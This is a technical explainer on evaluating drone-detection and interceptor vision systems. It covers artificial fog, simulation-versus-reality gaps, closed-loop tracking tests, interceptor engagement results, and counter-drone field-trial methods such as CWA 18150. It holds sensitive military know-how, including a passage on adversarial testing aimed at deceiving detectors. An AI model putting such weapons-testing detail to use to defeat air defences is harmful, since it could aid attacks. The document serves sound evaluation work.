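new brightness = *t* × clear brightness + (1 − *t*) × *A*, where *t* = e^(−*β* × *d*)

Here *d* is the distance to the object and *t* is the share of its light that reaches the camera. In real fog with a visibility of about a kilometre, β is roughly 0.003 per metre. At that value, about 64% of the light from a drone at 150 m reaches the camera, 26% at 450 m and 5% at 1,000 m.

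Simulating fog realistically requires the distance to each object, which ordinary video does not record. Levy Birkental and colleagues used a stand-in for distance that puts the thickest fog at the centre of the picture, where the larger drones cluster most tightly. Real fog hides distant drones first, and those look small. The study's finding that small drones lost no more of their score than large ones (96.0% against 97.5% in the heaviest fog) is therefore weak evidence about real fog. The fog parameter β also cannot be converted into metres of visibility, so a crew could not compare a limit of 0.09 with a weather report.

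The team checked the effect of this choice by spreading the fog evenly over the picture. At β = 0.05, the detector trained on clear images scored 0.492 with the even fog, instead of 0.373. If the requirement were 0.40, it would pass with the even fog but fail with the original fog.

Artificial fog can also make a drone easier to detect than real fog would, because the formula shrinks the camera noise already in the image along with the contrast. A real camera adds its noise after the light has passed through the fog. For example, a drone 12 brightness levels above a sky with a standard deviation of 4 has a contrast ratio of 3. If *t* is 0.25, the formula shrinks the difference to 3 and the standard deviation to 1, so the ratio stays at 3. If all the variation in the sky were camera noise, real fog would leave the standard deviation at 4, and the ratio would fall to 0.75.

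Other artificial disturbances have similar faults.

| Disturbance | What testers do to the recording | How the real effect differs |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | Smear all pixels in one direction | The drone and the background blur differently |
| Low contrast | Pull brightness values towards the average | Camera noise keeps its full strength |
| Compression | Save the video again at a lower data rate | The camera compresses a fresh picture, not an already compressed one |
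| Smaller target | Shrink the frame | A distant drone has more haze in front of it, and shrinking averages out noise |

Comparisons between disturbances are weaker still. Levy Birkental and colleagues conclude that dense fog harms detection more than torrential rain. They base this on a fall in their detector's mAP at a threshold of 0.5 from 0.956 to 0.048 in fog, compared with a fall from 0.956 to 0.479 in artificial rain in an earlier study by Munir and colleagues. The difference depends on how severe each team made its heaviest setting.

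Footage from a few foggy days at the depot would help to calibrate the artificial fog. The team could film a drone at known distances beside a visibility meter, find the strength of artificial fog that gives the same contrast, and check whether the detector misses a similar share of drones in the real and artificial fog images.

### Building a picture from nothing

In simulation, the whole image is synthetic. For *SimD3*, Pandat, Muvva and colleagues (2026) generated 178,639 images with Unreal Engine 5, a video-game engine, and AirSim, an add-on that simulates drones and cameras. They placed 15 drone models, eight with payloads, in virtual cities, parks and countryside, along with eight bird models that flap, glide and bank. The drones flew circles and spirals past six virtual cameras that together covered the whole horizon. The engine computes each pixel from the shapes, surfaces and light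 in the scene and records which object the pixel shows, so a script can draw the bounding boxes.

A game engine also stores the distance to each object, so simulated fog can thicken with distance. SimD3 repeats the same scenes in fog and snow of increasing strength, so it could be used to plot the kind of curve described above.

*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, a review from Dutch and Swedish defence research institutes (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), describes image generators that produce complete scenes from a text prompt, insert objects into real photographs, or turn a daytime picture into a night one. These methods need no three-dimensional models, but people may have to check the pictures and draw boxes around the objects.

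Developers use simulated images to train models, and testers use them to evaluate models, but the two uses have different requirements. *SDQM* (2025), which proposes a quality measure for synthetic datasets, says the established way to assess such data is to train a model on synthetic images and test it on real ones. This measures how useful the images are for training. In a review, Hofmeijer and colleagues report that several studies found wide variation in lighting, textures and backgrounds helps training more than realism does. A detector might therefore learn well from unrealistic images, such as purple drones over striped fields, but its miss rate on those images would not indicate how often it would miss real drones. They add that researchers have explored simulation for testing far less than for training.

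### The measured gap

In *Quantifying the Simulation-Reality Gap for Deep Learning-Based Drone Detection*, an early measurement of that gap for drones, Dieter, Weinmann and colleagues (2023) trained a detector only on simulated images from Unreal Engine and AirSim. The detector had an mAP of 0.877 on similar simulated images and between 0.432 and 0.656 on four sets of real ones. On a fifth real set, it missed 79% of the drones.

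In one set of real images, nearly all of the detector's false detections were of the same traffic sign, and in another they were of the same car. The team added a traffic sign to the simulation and retrained the detector, which cut the share of false detections on the first set by 44 percentage points. But the retrained detector missed more drones until the team also trained it on a small number of real images.

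Including 5% or less real images in the retraining data raised the mAP by 40 to 50 points, mainly on three of the real sets. Two of those sets had supplied the real images, and the third shared a camera position and drone model with one of them, so the gain partly reflects familiar scenes. On the fourth set, which is a fairer test, a detector trained only on real images scored 0.827, and detectors trained on simulated images plus at most 1% real ones scored between 0.788 and 0.863.

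Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest that a detector trained on simulated images can come to rely on flaws in the simulation, and that a few real images may correct these shortcuts. They leave open why so few are enough. They also doubt that the gap between simulation and reality can be closed completely, because nobody can simulate variations they haven't anticipated.

Later datasets were larger and more varied. Lenhard, Weinmann and colleagues (2025) found in *SynDroneVision* that combining simulated images with real ones improved several YOLO detectors. Their dataset has 140,038 images but no birds. The later SimD3 dataset includes birds. Pandat's team trained YOLOv5m and a larger, modified version of it. The table gives both models' mAP at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

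| Training images | Test images | YOLOv5m | Modified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimD3 | SimD3 | 0.961 | 0.975 |
| SimD3 and DUT-AntiUAV (real) | DUT-AntiUAV | 0.645 | 0.823 |
| SimD3 and DUT-AntiUAV | VisioDECT (real, unseen) | 0.192 | 0.218 |
| SimD3 and DUT-AntiUAV | LRDD (real, unseen) | 0.232 | 0.379 |

A near-perfect score on simulated images did not predict performance on the two unseen real datasets, even after training that included real images. The simulation may not explain all of the drop, because detectors trained on real footage also do badly on unfamiliar real footage. The paper does not test a detector trained on DUT-AntiUAV alone, which would be needed to separate the effect of simulated training data from that of unfamiliar footage.

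The value of the simulated birds is also unproven, because Pandat's team did not compare detectors trained with and without them. The main training run used only images containing a drone, so it left out the 51,036 images that show only birds. Those images come closest to the depot's usual view, an empty sky with the occasional gull.

### When a simulator counts as evidence

A simulator can produce the right average for the wrong reasons. For *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues (2024) recreated an Eindhoven road junction in a game engine and tested vehicle detectors on real and simulated images of it. The Dutch defence ministry paid for part of the work. The table shows the average precision of the larger of two detectors at an overlap threshold of 0.25.

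| Condition | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Day, rain | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Night, dry | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Night, rain | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The real and simulated images gave nearly the same score for a rainy night, but for different reasons. In the real images, darkness lowered the detector's score by 0.03, and rain at night lowered it by a further 0.15. In the simulation, darkness lowered the score by 0.17 and rain had no effect. An army that relied on the simulation might buy a better night camera and ignore the rain. The scores from real images are uncertain too, because each is based on 60 frames from one 15-minute video.

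The depot's team would therefore have to compare individual failures as well as averages. The six misses in its 200 real approaches all happened in front of trees. If a simulation of those approaches also produced six misses, but all against a low sun, the detection rate would be 97% in both tests even though the simulation had reproduced none of the real failures.

Labelling differences can distort comparisons between simulated and real images. In one scene from a set of German street videos, the larger detector had 1,681 misses on the simulated copy and 345 on the real version. This was partly because the software labelled hidden cars that a person could hardly see, while human annotators skipped them. Testers need to apply the same rule about hidden objects to both sets before they compare misses.

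Significance tests cannot establish whether a simulator is close enough to reality. In another of the street scenes, the detector averaged 0.50 on both versions, yet a test on matched pairs of frames found a significant difference. Significance depends partly on the number of frames, so even a trivial difference becomes significant with enough of them, and a serious one may be missed with too few. A better approach is to set a margin beforehand, based on how large a difference would change the decision, say three percentage points, and require the whole confidence interval for the difference to stay within it. Two days of real flights in similar conditions can show whether that margin is realistic, since a simulator cannot reasonably be expected to match reality more closely than one real day matches another.

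If an army uses the simulator to choose between detectors, the simulator must also rank them correctly. Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, using images taken from drones rather than images of drones. Four models for detecting road debris ranked in the same order on 76 real and 200 generated images. The best model was clearly ahead on both sets, but the order of the other three was uncertain. Although the rankings matched, the weakest model made 1.9 false detections per real image and 10.2 per generated one.

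Their other comparison, on vehicles and pedestrians, gave a different result. Faster R-CNN ranked first of four detectors on real images, with an average precision of 20.5%, but last on generated ones, with 26.4%. RF-DETR ranked second on real images, with 19.1%, and first on generated ones, with 39.1%. The four scores on real images were within 2.2 points of each other and had no confidence intervals, so their order may be partly due to chance. The real and generated images also showed different scenes. Even so, choosing a detector by its score on generated images would have missed the one that scored highest on real images.

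A separate check of the same generated images found too few small targets. In three of the five scenarios, about 1% or less of the generated boxes fell in the size range of the smallest quarter of real boxes. A drone test set with that fault would leave out the hardest detections.

*Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (2024) found closer agreement between results on artificially and naturally occluded objects. Models moved only one or two places in the ranking between the two types of occlusion. The paper concludes that artificial occlusion is a better guide to large differences between models than to small ones.

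The simulator has to be compared with real flights that were not used to build it. If the depot's team adjusts the simulated trees until the detector misses the same six approaches, the agreement shows only that the adjustment worked. New flights, preferably with another drone or at another part of the forest edge, would show whether the simulator predicts anything. Fokkinga and colleagues looked for a way to validate a simulation without real test data and did not find one.

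They see more promise in using simulation to find conditions that might defeat a detector, and then collecting real pictures of those conditions. This use tolerates errors better, because if the simulator wrongly predicts a failure, the unit wastes only a few flights. But if it misses a real weakness, as with the rain in Eindhoven, nobody will know to look for it.

### Opponents who adapt

An enemy, unlike the weather, looks for a detector's weak points. Suppose a detector fails in 1% of the situations it is meant to handle. A random test of 100 situations has a 37% chance of including none of these failures, and the average success rate across such tests would be 99%. An enemy who discovers and keeps exploiting those situations could get every drone through.

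Adversarial robustness is a detector's ability to keep working when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. To test it, a separate team tries to deceive the detector within agreed limits. The score is usually the share of drones that the detector still finds under a stated set of changes, up to a stated strength. It may overstate robustness, because a real opponent can use changes outside that set. It may also understate robustness, because a deception that works on a stored picture can fail at another distance or angle, or against radar.

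The score also goes out of date when either side changes something. A detector retrained on known deceptions will score well if the testers repeat them, so the testing team has to start again with knowledge of the fix and look for something new. Such training may have wider benefits. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite work in which training on deliberately altered images made a classifier rely more on shape and less on texture, and so cope better with other changes in its input. That work concerned general image classification, so the result still needs checking on drones a few pixels wide.

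The tables of required trials do not apply to these tests, because they are valid only if the tested approaches resemble future ones, and an opponent will try to make future approaches different. A report should state what the testing team knew about the detector, how long the team worked, how many attempts it made and what counted as success. "Four people who could not inspect the model failed to deceive it in ten days" is a narrower claim than a percentage, but a commander can use it to judge whether the enemy has more people or time. The detailed findings need the same protection as the sealed test recordings, because they would be just as useful to an enemy.

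## Tests of tracking and terminal guidance in motion

In tests on benchmarks, fogged recordings and simulated images, a detector's output does not affect the frames it sees next. In an engagement, the output turns the camera or steers the interceptor, which changes the next frame. Engineers call this a closed loop, and a test on fixed recordings an open-loop test. A model can do well in an open-loop test and still fail in flight, because delays and errors can build up from one frame to the next in a closed loop.

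### How one error changes the next picture

Suppose the depot's camera is following a quadcopter when the tracker switches to a gull, and the two move apart at 2 degrees per second as seen from the camera. The mount keeps the gull centred, so in a view 10 degrees wide the quadcopter leaves the picture after 2.5 seconds, and the tracker can no longer recover it. A replay of the same approach uses footage from a camera that someone kept pointed at the quadcopter, so the tracker can return to it at any moment and lose only a few frames from its score.

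Most replays also ignore delay, because testers compare each bounding box with the frame it came from, however long the computation took. At a closing speed of 80 m/s, the interceptor and its target get 8 m closer during a 100-millisecond delay. Most of that distance is along the line of approach, so the delay does not mean an 8 m miss, but it leaves less time for corrections. An interceptor 80 m from its target has one second left, and each such delay uses a tenth of it.

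Sideways movement does more harm. If the target starts to turn at 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity, it is 0.1 m off its expected path after 100 milliseconds and 2.5 m off after half a second. The displacement grows with the square of the time, so a short gap in tracking may be harmless while one five times as long causes a miss.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared the scores of eight self-driving methods on recorded data with their closed-loop scores. The usual open-loop measure, the distance between the planned path and the recorded one, did not correlate significantly with closed-loop performance. A composite score that also included safety and progress had a correlation of 0.90, although some methods still ranked differently in the two tests. Recordings can therefore predict closed-loop results if the score measures the right things, but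 eight methods are a small sample.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a reason for the disagreement that also applies to the gull. An open-loop test puts the software in situations an expert driver got into, whereas in a closed-loop test the software's own actions lead to the situations it faces. *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?* (2026) found a similar mismatch in software that estimates a robot's position. The versions with the smallest errors when running without measurements did not always keep the robot closest to its path.

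### Six kinds of test

Developers usually start with cheap tests that they can repeat exactly and move towards expensive ones that resemble an engagement.

| Test | What testers measure | What they hold fixed | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Detections, locks and processing time | Every frame | The effect of the output on the next picture |
| Software simulation | Losses of lock and miss distance over many runs | Everything except the condition under study | Real optics and anything the simulation leaves out |
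| Hardware-in-the-loop | Delay and behaviour of real equipment | The simulated scene or target | Whichever parts are still simulated |
| Carried sensor that does not steer | Detection range, lock retention and false locks | The flight path, which a pilot chooses | Whether the model would keep the target in view |
| Cooperative target | Closest approach with the model steering | The target's type and planned route | Contact, and a target with unknown behaviour |
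| Live interception | Whether the target comes down | The site and the type of target | Other conditions, and often the cause of a failure |

Replay works well for isolating one piece of software. In *Project SCOUT*, Yousuf, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe a small drone that detects an incoming drone and moves to block its path. They compared versions of its software on a sequence of 1,827 frames. Without a filter for implausible jumps, the software made 1,195 detections, 30 of them false. The filter removed all 30 false detections and one correct one. A closed-loop test would be needed to show whether the drone also flies better with the filter.

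In software simulation, the computer calculates what the interceptor's camera would see as the interceptor moves. Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, used this method before flying a small interceptor aircraft controlled by a neural network. They varied one condition at a time and counted a run as a success if the interceptor came within 3 m of the target. It succeeded in 83% of runs that began behind the target, 58% of head-on runs and 47% of runs that began at 45 degrees. Each figure comes from 144 runs, far more than a team could practically fly for one approach angle.

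Those runs used a formula in place of a real detector. The formula made detections rarer with distance and grouped missed detections together, but the team had no measurements of the real detector's performance to base it on. The training simulation also contained no false detections of birds, clouds or other aircraft. After the flights, the team found a programming error that had made turning about twice as hard during training. The team corrected the error before calculating the percentages above, but the network used in the flights had been trained with the error.

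Hardware-in-the-loop tests replace some of the simulated parts with real ones. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a real quadcopter chased a simulated drone around an 8 m by 8 m indoor arena. A motion-capture system supplied the quadcopter's position, so the test covered the airframe, the radio link and the control software but not vision. To test vision, engineers can point the real camera at a screen and time how long a change in the picture takes to reach the flight controller. A thermal camera needs a special projector because an ordinary screen does not reproduce a drone's heat.

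Timing only part of the processing chain can overstate a system's speed. Yousuf's detection software processed 48 frames per second on the drone's own computer, not counting the camera and image transport. In a test flight, it output about 32 results per second.

Flights with a carried sensor add real vibration, light and backgrounds. A pilot flies the approaches while the model runs without controlling anything. The team compares the model's output with the target's logged position, and can also log the commands the model would have given. This is a safe way to find faults like the one van Hamersveld and colleagues found in early flights, when the detector struggled with a thin target seen from behind against a cluttered background. But a skilled pilot keeps the target near the centre of the picture, which makes tracking easier than it would be if the model were steering.

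In tests with a cooperative target, the vision model steers the defending drone and the target's crew works with the testers. Yousuf and colleagues flew their blocking drone indoors against a small, manually piloted drone with propeller guards. The detector had scored an mAP of 0.955 on still images of that drone. During a 105-second flight, 92.2% of the detector's messages contained a valid detection, the longest gap between messages was 0.1 seconds, and the reported position made two large jumps. The mAP and the share of valid detections measure different things, so the difference between them does not mean that performance fell by three points in flight. The gaps between messages and the jumps in position matter more to a flight controller, and the mAP could not have predicted them.

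The team chose this flight as representative of several. It did not report how often the drone blocked its opponent, explaining that the outcome depended on the target's pilot and on safety interventions, and it acknowledges this omission as a limitation.

### Twenty engagements with one interceptor

Van Hamersveld's team published the outcome of each engagement. They first tested the whole system at once and could not tell whether the detector or the controller had caused a failure. They therefore replaced the detector with software that calculated where a virtual target at known coordinates would appear in the picture. These tests still used a real aircraft in real wind, but the target's bounding box was never missing. The review *Active Visual Perception* (2025) recommends comparing a system, where feasible, with an "oracle" version that receives the right answer.

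| Target | Engagements | Counted as interceptions | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual, stationary | 6 | 5 | 1 turned away about 70 m from the target |
| Virtual, moving | 8 | 4 | 2 misses, 2 aborted |
| Real fixed-wing drone | 6 | 3 | 3 failures, including 1 chase of the wrong object |

Against the moving virtual target, the interceptor came within 0.3 m on its best run but failed in four of eight engagements. These engagements used no detector, so detection errors could not have caused the failures. In the two aborted runs, the interceptor steered away, probably because the software's estimate of the target's distance and position had become unreasonable.

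The criterion for "interception" differs between the rows. In two of the five successes against the stationary target, the pilot switched the network off just before the aircraft reached the target, and it flew on through without further steering. Excluding those two leaves three successes out of six. For the moving virtual target, the aircraft had to come within 3 m to count as an interception. With the real drone, both pilots took over to prevent a collision, and the distances estimated from onboard camera pictures were about 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 m. The last two are probably too high, because the interceptor passed under the target after the picture was taken. The target's flight log became corrupted 17 seconds after launch, so there is no independent record of how close the aircraft came.

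None of the three distances estimated from pictures meets the 3 m criterion. Because the pilots intervened, it is also unknown whether the interceptor would have hit. With three successes in six attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 12% to 88%, even if the attempts are independent.

The test team should also decide before the flights how to count aborted runs, because deciding afterwards would let it choose the higher figure. The success rate against the moving virtual target is 50% if the two aborted runs count as failures and 67% if they are excluded.

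### Losing the target, following the wrong one and breaking off

Testers cause lock failures deliberately because they cannot wait for them to happen by chance. They can fly the target behind a row of trees, or use software to withhold the video for 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds. Withholding the video gives exact, repeatable gaps but leaves out the confusing frames in which a half-hidden drone merges with a branch, so a thorough test uses both methods.

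The team then measures lock retention and reacquisition time against the target's logged position rather than the tracker's own status. In the fifth engagement with the real drone, van Hamersveld's interceptor detected nothing for 1.7 seconds and may have locked onto other objects before it found the drone. At a closing speed of 80 m/s, the gap between them would shrink by 136 m in that time.

Testers can check for wrong-target switches by having two drones cross in the interceptor's view, one approved as a target and the other friendly. They record which drone the interceptor follows afterwards and repeat the crossing at several distances. They also swap the roles, because a tracker that always follows the larger drone would otherwise pass whenever the larger one was the target. Testers cannot control when and where birds fly, so they have to add them to simulations or carry the sensor for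 many hours in places where birds are common.

This test should also include the operators. Before van Hamersveld's team handed control to the network, operators checked the camera feed to confirm that the detector had found the target. In the first engagement with the real drone, they mistakenly confirmed a bird or another aircraft as the target. Their check was not independent, because the detector used the same feed. A radar track or the target's own reported position might have revealed the mistake.

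The interceptor then chased that object. Six seconds into the engagement, it had gone 3.7 seconds without a detection and was still flying normally on its last estimate. The paper presents this as a strength, because an interceptor that keeps going may find its target again. But a unit with friendly aircraft nearby has reason to demand a limit on the time without a detection. The team has to agree on that limit before the test and then check that the interceptor breaks off at that point. The drone in *Project SCOUT* receives a command to stop moving when its latest detection is too old. That is reasonable for a hovering drone but not for an aircraft that has to keep moving to stay in the air.

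A test of safe abort starts with a trigger, such as an operator's order, a lost target, a broken radio link or a boundary that the interceptor must not cross. Testers measure the time until the interceptor is on a path clear of the target and record where it ends up. If an operator needs one second to notice a mistake, and the radio link and the turn take another second, an interceptor closing at 80 m/s travels 160 m in those two seconds. The operator could not stop the attack in time if the error first became visible at 100 m. Testers should therefore report abort success by distance to the target, along with the number of times the interceptor broke off a correct attack.

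The test should continue after a miss. Van Hamersveld's simulated runs ended when the interceptor reached the target. In real flights, the network kept control after the interceptor passed through the virtual target, and in three of the runs the interceptor turned sharply to bring the target back into view. Such a turn could help it make a second attempt, but could also take it towards something else.

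### The X-62A flights

The US Air Force carried out a larger programme of staged tests with a crewed fighter. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demonstrates AI for Air-to-Air Tactical Intercepts* (2024) reports that AI software flew a real jet against a virtual adversary that year. TWZ reports that the Air Force had also flown the Legion Pod, an infrared sensor, on an MQ-20 drone to demonstrate detection and tracking. In April 2026, the HAVE HEAT tests combined a live sensor with a live target, using the X-62A, a fighter modified for research.

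The pod tracked a T-38 training jet with a pilot aboard, according to AIN's *USAF Demonstrates AI Controlled Fighter Intercepts* (2026). The AI software used the pod's data to steer the X-62A into position, with a safety pilot on board throughout. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights. Earlier tests used simulated targets because engineers have to isolate one problem at a time, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*.

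Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that the team completed all ground testing within three months. A parallel programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested safety rules that prevent autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by their users. An interceptor drone needs similar rules to keep it within its assigned airspace during a chase.

The flights show that AI software can steer an aircraft using live infrared data, but not how well it would perform against small drones. A T-38 has a wingspan of 7.7 m, so at the same distance and through the same lens, it spans about 15 times as many pixels across as a half-metre quadcopter. Its jet engines are also much hotter than a quadcopter's electric motors. The Legion Pod is an operational fighter sensor, whereas an interceptor drone carries a small, cheap camera. Each intercept ended in what Lockheed Martin calls a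 "tactical intercept position", not in contact, so the flights did not test the last metres.

Lockheed Martin also does not give the number of attempts, the number of failures or the distances, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate. If there were 27 independent attempts and all succeeded, the lower 95% confidence bound on the success rate would be just under 90%.

### How often interceptors hit in demonstrations

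Marc C. Lange, writing online as techwars (2026), claims that most demonstrations include "either no or only very few takedowns of target drones". He says he tests interceptor drones from an opponent's point of view. He blames the difficulty of autonomy, messy real-world conditions, and buyers who do not understand either. He gives no figures, and he made the claim while announcing a series of articles on the subject.

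The most relevant evidence comes from Falcon Peak, a US trial in the Arizona desert with products from about 20 companies. Vedomosti, citing Bloomberg, reports that two interceptors only grazed the target, another hit it without destroying it, and one drone could not take off because of the heat. There were also at least two takedowns. A Bumblebee interceptor that had grazed its target destroyed it on the next flight, and one from Harmattan AI brought its target down in less than two minutes.

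These results fit Lange's description but don't prove it, because the report does not give the total number of attempts. The Bumblebee's takedown also followed a software change. Each version has only one reported attempt, so one graze and one takedown do not give a 50% success rate for either.

*At a NATO range in Latvia, hits and misses* (Ruitenberg, 2026) reports similarly mixed results in Europe. Other test organisers and manufacturers disclose less. In November 2026, US soldiers in Poland tested the FD-1, an interceptor that a person steers by video. El Cronista's *Instead of firing pricey missiles at cheap drones* reports that the Army has not released the number of interceptors used or targets hit. Those figures would describe the performance of human pilots anyway, as do many results from wartime use.

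Airbus (2026) announced that its Bird of Prey interceptor had autonomously found and classified an attack drone, then engaged it with a missile. Because this was one mission and the missile made the final approach, it provides little evidence about interceptors that fly into their targets. Chris Sylvan of Cambridge Aerospace told Janes that the company's Skyhammer interceptor is 70% effective across "all of our activity". Buyers need to know the number of attempts, because the 95% confidence interval would be 35% to 93% for seven successes in ten attempts, but 67% to 73% for 700 in 1,000. They also need to know whether "effective" means a hit, a destroyed target or a completed flight.

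Lange's claim is plausible but unproven, partly because a demonstration without a takedown is not always a failure. Van Hamersveld's team planned to break off before contact, and others may do the same to save equipment or protect people on the ground. Such a demonstration can test tracking well, but a maker should not present it as proof that the interceptor destroys drones.

Testers can publish every attempt, even when the results are poor. *Threading the Needle* (2025) describes trials by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, of drones that had to navigate without GPS. At a May 2017 event, the drones had to fly through vegetation and a warehouse and then return. They reached the goal in 49 of 303 runs and got back to the start in 23. An equivalent record for interceptors would list the attempts, aborted runs, misses, hits and destroyed targets for each version of the software.

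## Field trials against real drones

In a field trial, testers set up a complete counter-drone system outdoors and fly real drones towards it. They record where each drone flies, so they can check every alarm against a known position. A trial costs far more than a replay of recordings, but it tests the radar cue, the camera mount and the crew together in real weather.

### One flight, from take-off to score

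Suppose a team tests the depot's system with a quadcopter programmed to take off 1,500 m to the north, fly straight at the depot and turn back at 200 m. A GPS logger on board records the drone's position throughout. The EU-funded project COURAGEOUS used the same approach in trials in Greece, Belgium and Spain. *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* reports that testers also kept the autopilots' records in case the loggers' data contained errors.

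The system under test also keeps a log, and COURAGEOUS designed a common file format so that companies with very different sensors could deliver comparable logs. A sample record in GRVC Robotics Lab's *Intercepting C-UAS* contains a label ("UAV"), a latitude, longitude and height, an alarm with a certainty value, and the time in milliseconds. According to GRVC Robotics Lab's *Tracking and Detection*, the format separates continuous tracks from sporadic detections. If a drone disappears behind a building and returns, the company logs two tracks under one identity number, so testers can count the interruption.

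Millisecond timestamps are only useful if the clock is accurate. If the system's clock is one second off, a drone flying at 30 metres per second is 30 m from its logged position. Seen from the side at 450 m, that error is nearly 4 degrees, more than a third of the depot camera's field of view. Testers therefore set all the clocks to GPS time before the first flight and check them again after the last one. A clock error is also visible in the data, because the reported positions are always ahead of the drone or always behind it, whichever way it flies.

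Next, the testers match reported tracks to real drones. Mohamoud and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO first cut the logs to the time of the flight, convert all positions to the same coordinates and select the area of interest. A simple matching rule might then accept a track that stays within 50 m of the drone for three seconds. If the distance limit is too narrow, an imprecise track of a real drone counts as both a miss and a false alarm, and if it is too wide, the system gets credit for following a gull near the drone.

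A single camera measures direction but not distance. The COURAGEOUS format has a location type that records only bearing and elevation, as shown in GRVC Robotics Lab's *Basic concepts*. A track recorded this way fits any drone along the same line of sight. If one test drone is 300 m away and another is 900 m away directly behind it, nobody can tell from the log which one the camera found. The test team therefore has to plan routes that keep the drones apart as seen from the camera.

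Once the tracks are matched, software calculates the scores, and the planned route can affect them. One of TNO's measures, the far range ratio, is

(distance at farthest detection − shortest distance on the route) ÷ (longest distance − shortest distance)

If a drone flies in from 1,000 m to 200 m and the system first detects it at 600 m, the ratio is 400 ÷ 800 = 0.5. If the same flight starts at 700 m, the ratio is 400 ÷ 500 = 0.8, although the system performed no better. Scores from two trials are comparable only if the routes were the same, so a report should also give the distance in metres.

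### Blind flights and empty sky

A crew that expects a drone from the north at 10:15 will be looking north at that time, so COURAGEOUS added blind free flights to the scripted ones. Police units flew these without a set route to produce more erratic movements. The logger still recorded the path, so the testers had ground truth for these flights too.

A thorough blind test also includes periods with no drone. If a drone appears on every run, the crew soon learns to confirm every alarm, and the testers don't find out how the crew would react to a false alarm caused by a gull. The testers could schedule five take-offs at random times in a four-hour watch, without telling the crew when they will happen or how many there will be.

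Several of the usual measures do not work on runs without a drone. Mohamoud and colleagues' false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are false, is 100% on such a run whether the system raises one alarm or fifty. In an appendix, they instead divide false alarms by the sum of false alarms and true negatives, but they acknowledge that nobody can count the true negatives without knowing the birds' flight paths. Their formula for "track spuriousness", the share of current tracks that belong to no drone, likewise gives 100% at any moment of a run without a drone when there is at least one track.

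During runs with no drone flying, testers should count false alarms per hour and have an observer with binoculars note what caused each one. A unit can plan for false alarms only if it knows what causes them, such as gulls that cross at dusk.

### Repeatable or realistic

Developers want to repeat a test under controlled conditions to find a system's limits, while users want to know how it performs at all hours and in all weather, which nobody can control. *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* describes these as conflicting needs that a test method has to balance.

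If systems A and B each face 20 identical approaches at noon in clear weather, a large difference in their results probably comes from the systems, but the trial gives little evidence of how they perform at dusk or in drizzle. If each faces 20 free flights instead, the conditions are closer to service, but a difference may arise because the pilot flying against A stayed low behind the trees while the pilot flying against B flew high against the sky.

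Two systems being compared can observe the same free flight, so that both face the same drone, pilot and weather. But a tree may block one camera's view and not the other's, and two radars side by side may interfere with each other. A team can also repeat one simple scripted flight every morning. If a system does worse on that flight on Thursday than on Monday, the weather or the equipment has changed, and the team should recheck Thursday's other results.

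Detailed notes also help, because a later team that cannot recreate the weather can still check whether its own results came from similar conditions. CEN's *Unmanned aircraft systems* (2024), a test method from the European standards committee, lists what to record, including wind, humidity, whether the ground is dry, wet or snow-covered, photographs in each compass direction, and the software versions of both the system and the drone.

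### The European method

CEN's document, CWA 18150, came out of the COURAGEOUS project. Seventeen organisations developed and approved it, including police forces, research institutes, Interpol and companies such as Rheinmetall Air Defence. CEN stresses that it is not an official standard, and the project describes it as a pre-standard. ISO and bodies in Germany and Britain are working on their own documents.

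The project collected 823 drone incidents from around the world and questioned police forces and other users. From this material it developed ten scenarios:

- **Sensitive sites:** a prison, an airport, a nuclear plant and a government building
- **Public events:** a stadium, an outdoor concert, a political rally and an international summit
- **Borders:** a land border and a sea border

The prison received the highest risk score because it lies in a built-up area that nobody can fully control at all times. The summit received the lowest because the authorities can restrict the area and bring in several kinds of counter-drone equipment.

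None of the ten scenarios is set on a battlefield, though CEN calls military scenarios highly relevant and lets users add their own. To add one for the depot, a unit would describe what it has to protect, which drones it expects and from where, the terrain and weather, and the distance at which the system must raise the alarm.

Each scenario leads to requirements, which users rank as "shall" (essential), "should" (desirable) or "may" (optional). Each requirement states the limits the system must meet and whether testers will check them by inspection, analysis, demonstration or testing. Checking the requirement "The system shall detect a half-metre quadcopter by 450 m in daylight" requires test flights, but an engineer can check by inspection whether the software exports its log.

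CEN lists these measures for judging the results:

| Measure | How CEN defines it |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | Detected drones ÷ all drones |
| False alarm rate | False alarms ÷ all alarms |
| Tracking accuracy | Accurate trackings ÷ all trackings |
| Response time | Time from the drone's take-off to its detection |
| Interference | Effects on and from nearby electronics |

The response time depends heavily on where the pilot stands. Suppose a system detects a drone at 600 m as it approaches at 30 m/s. The response time is 80 seconds if the drone takes off 3,000 m away, but only 10 seconds if it takes off 900 m away. TNO's equivalent measure starts when the drone enters the area of interest, which avoids the problem as long as every test uses the same area.

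Inconsistent terminology also causes confusion. In CWA 18150, "classification" means telling a drone from an aeroplane or a balloon, and "identification" means naming the model, such as a DJI Phantom 4. TNO's method also uses "identification" for deciding whether a drone is friendly or hostile. "Verification" in CWA 18150 means confirming how dangerous a drone is, for example when an operator looks for a payload, which differs from verification in TEVV. A buyer who reads "identifies 95% of drones" has to ask which of these the seller tested.

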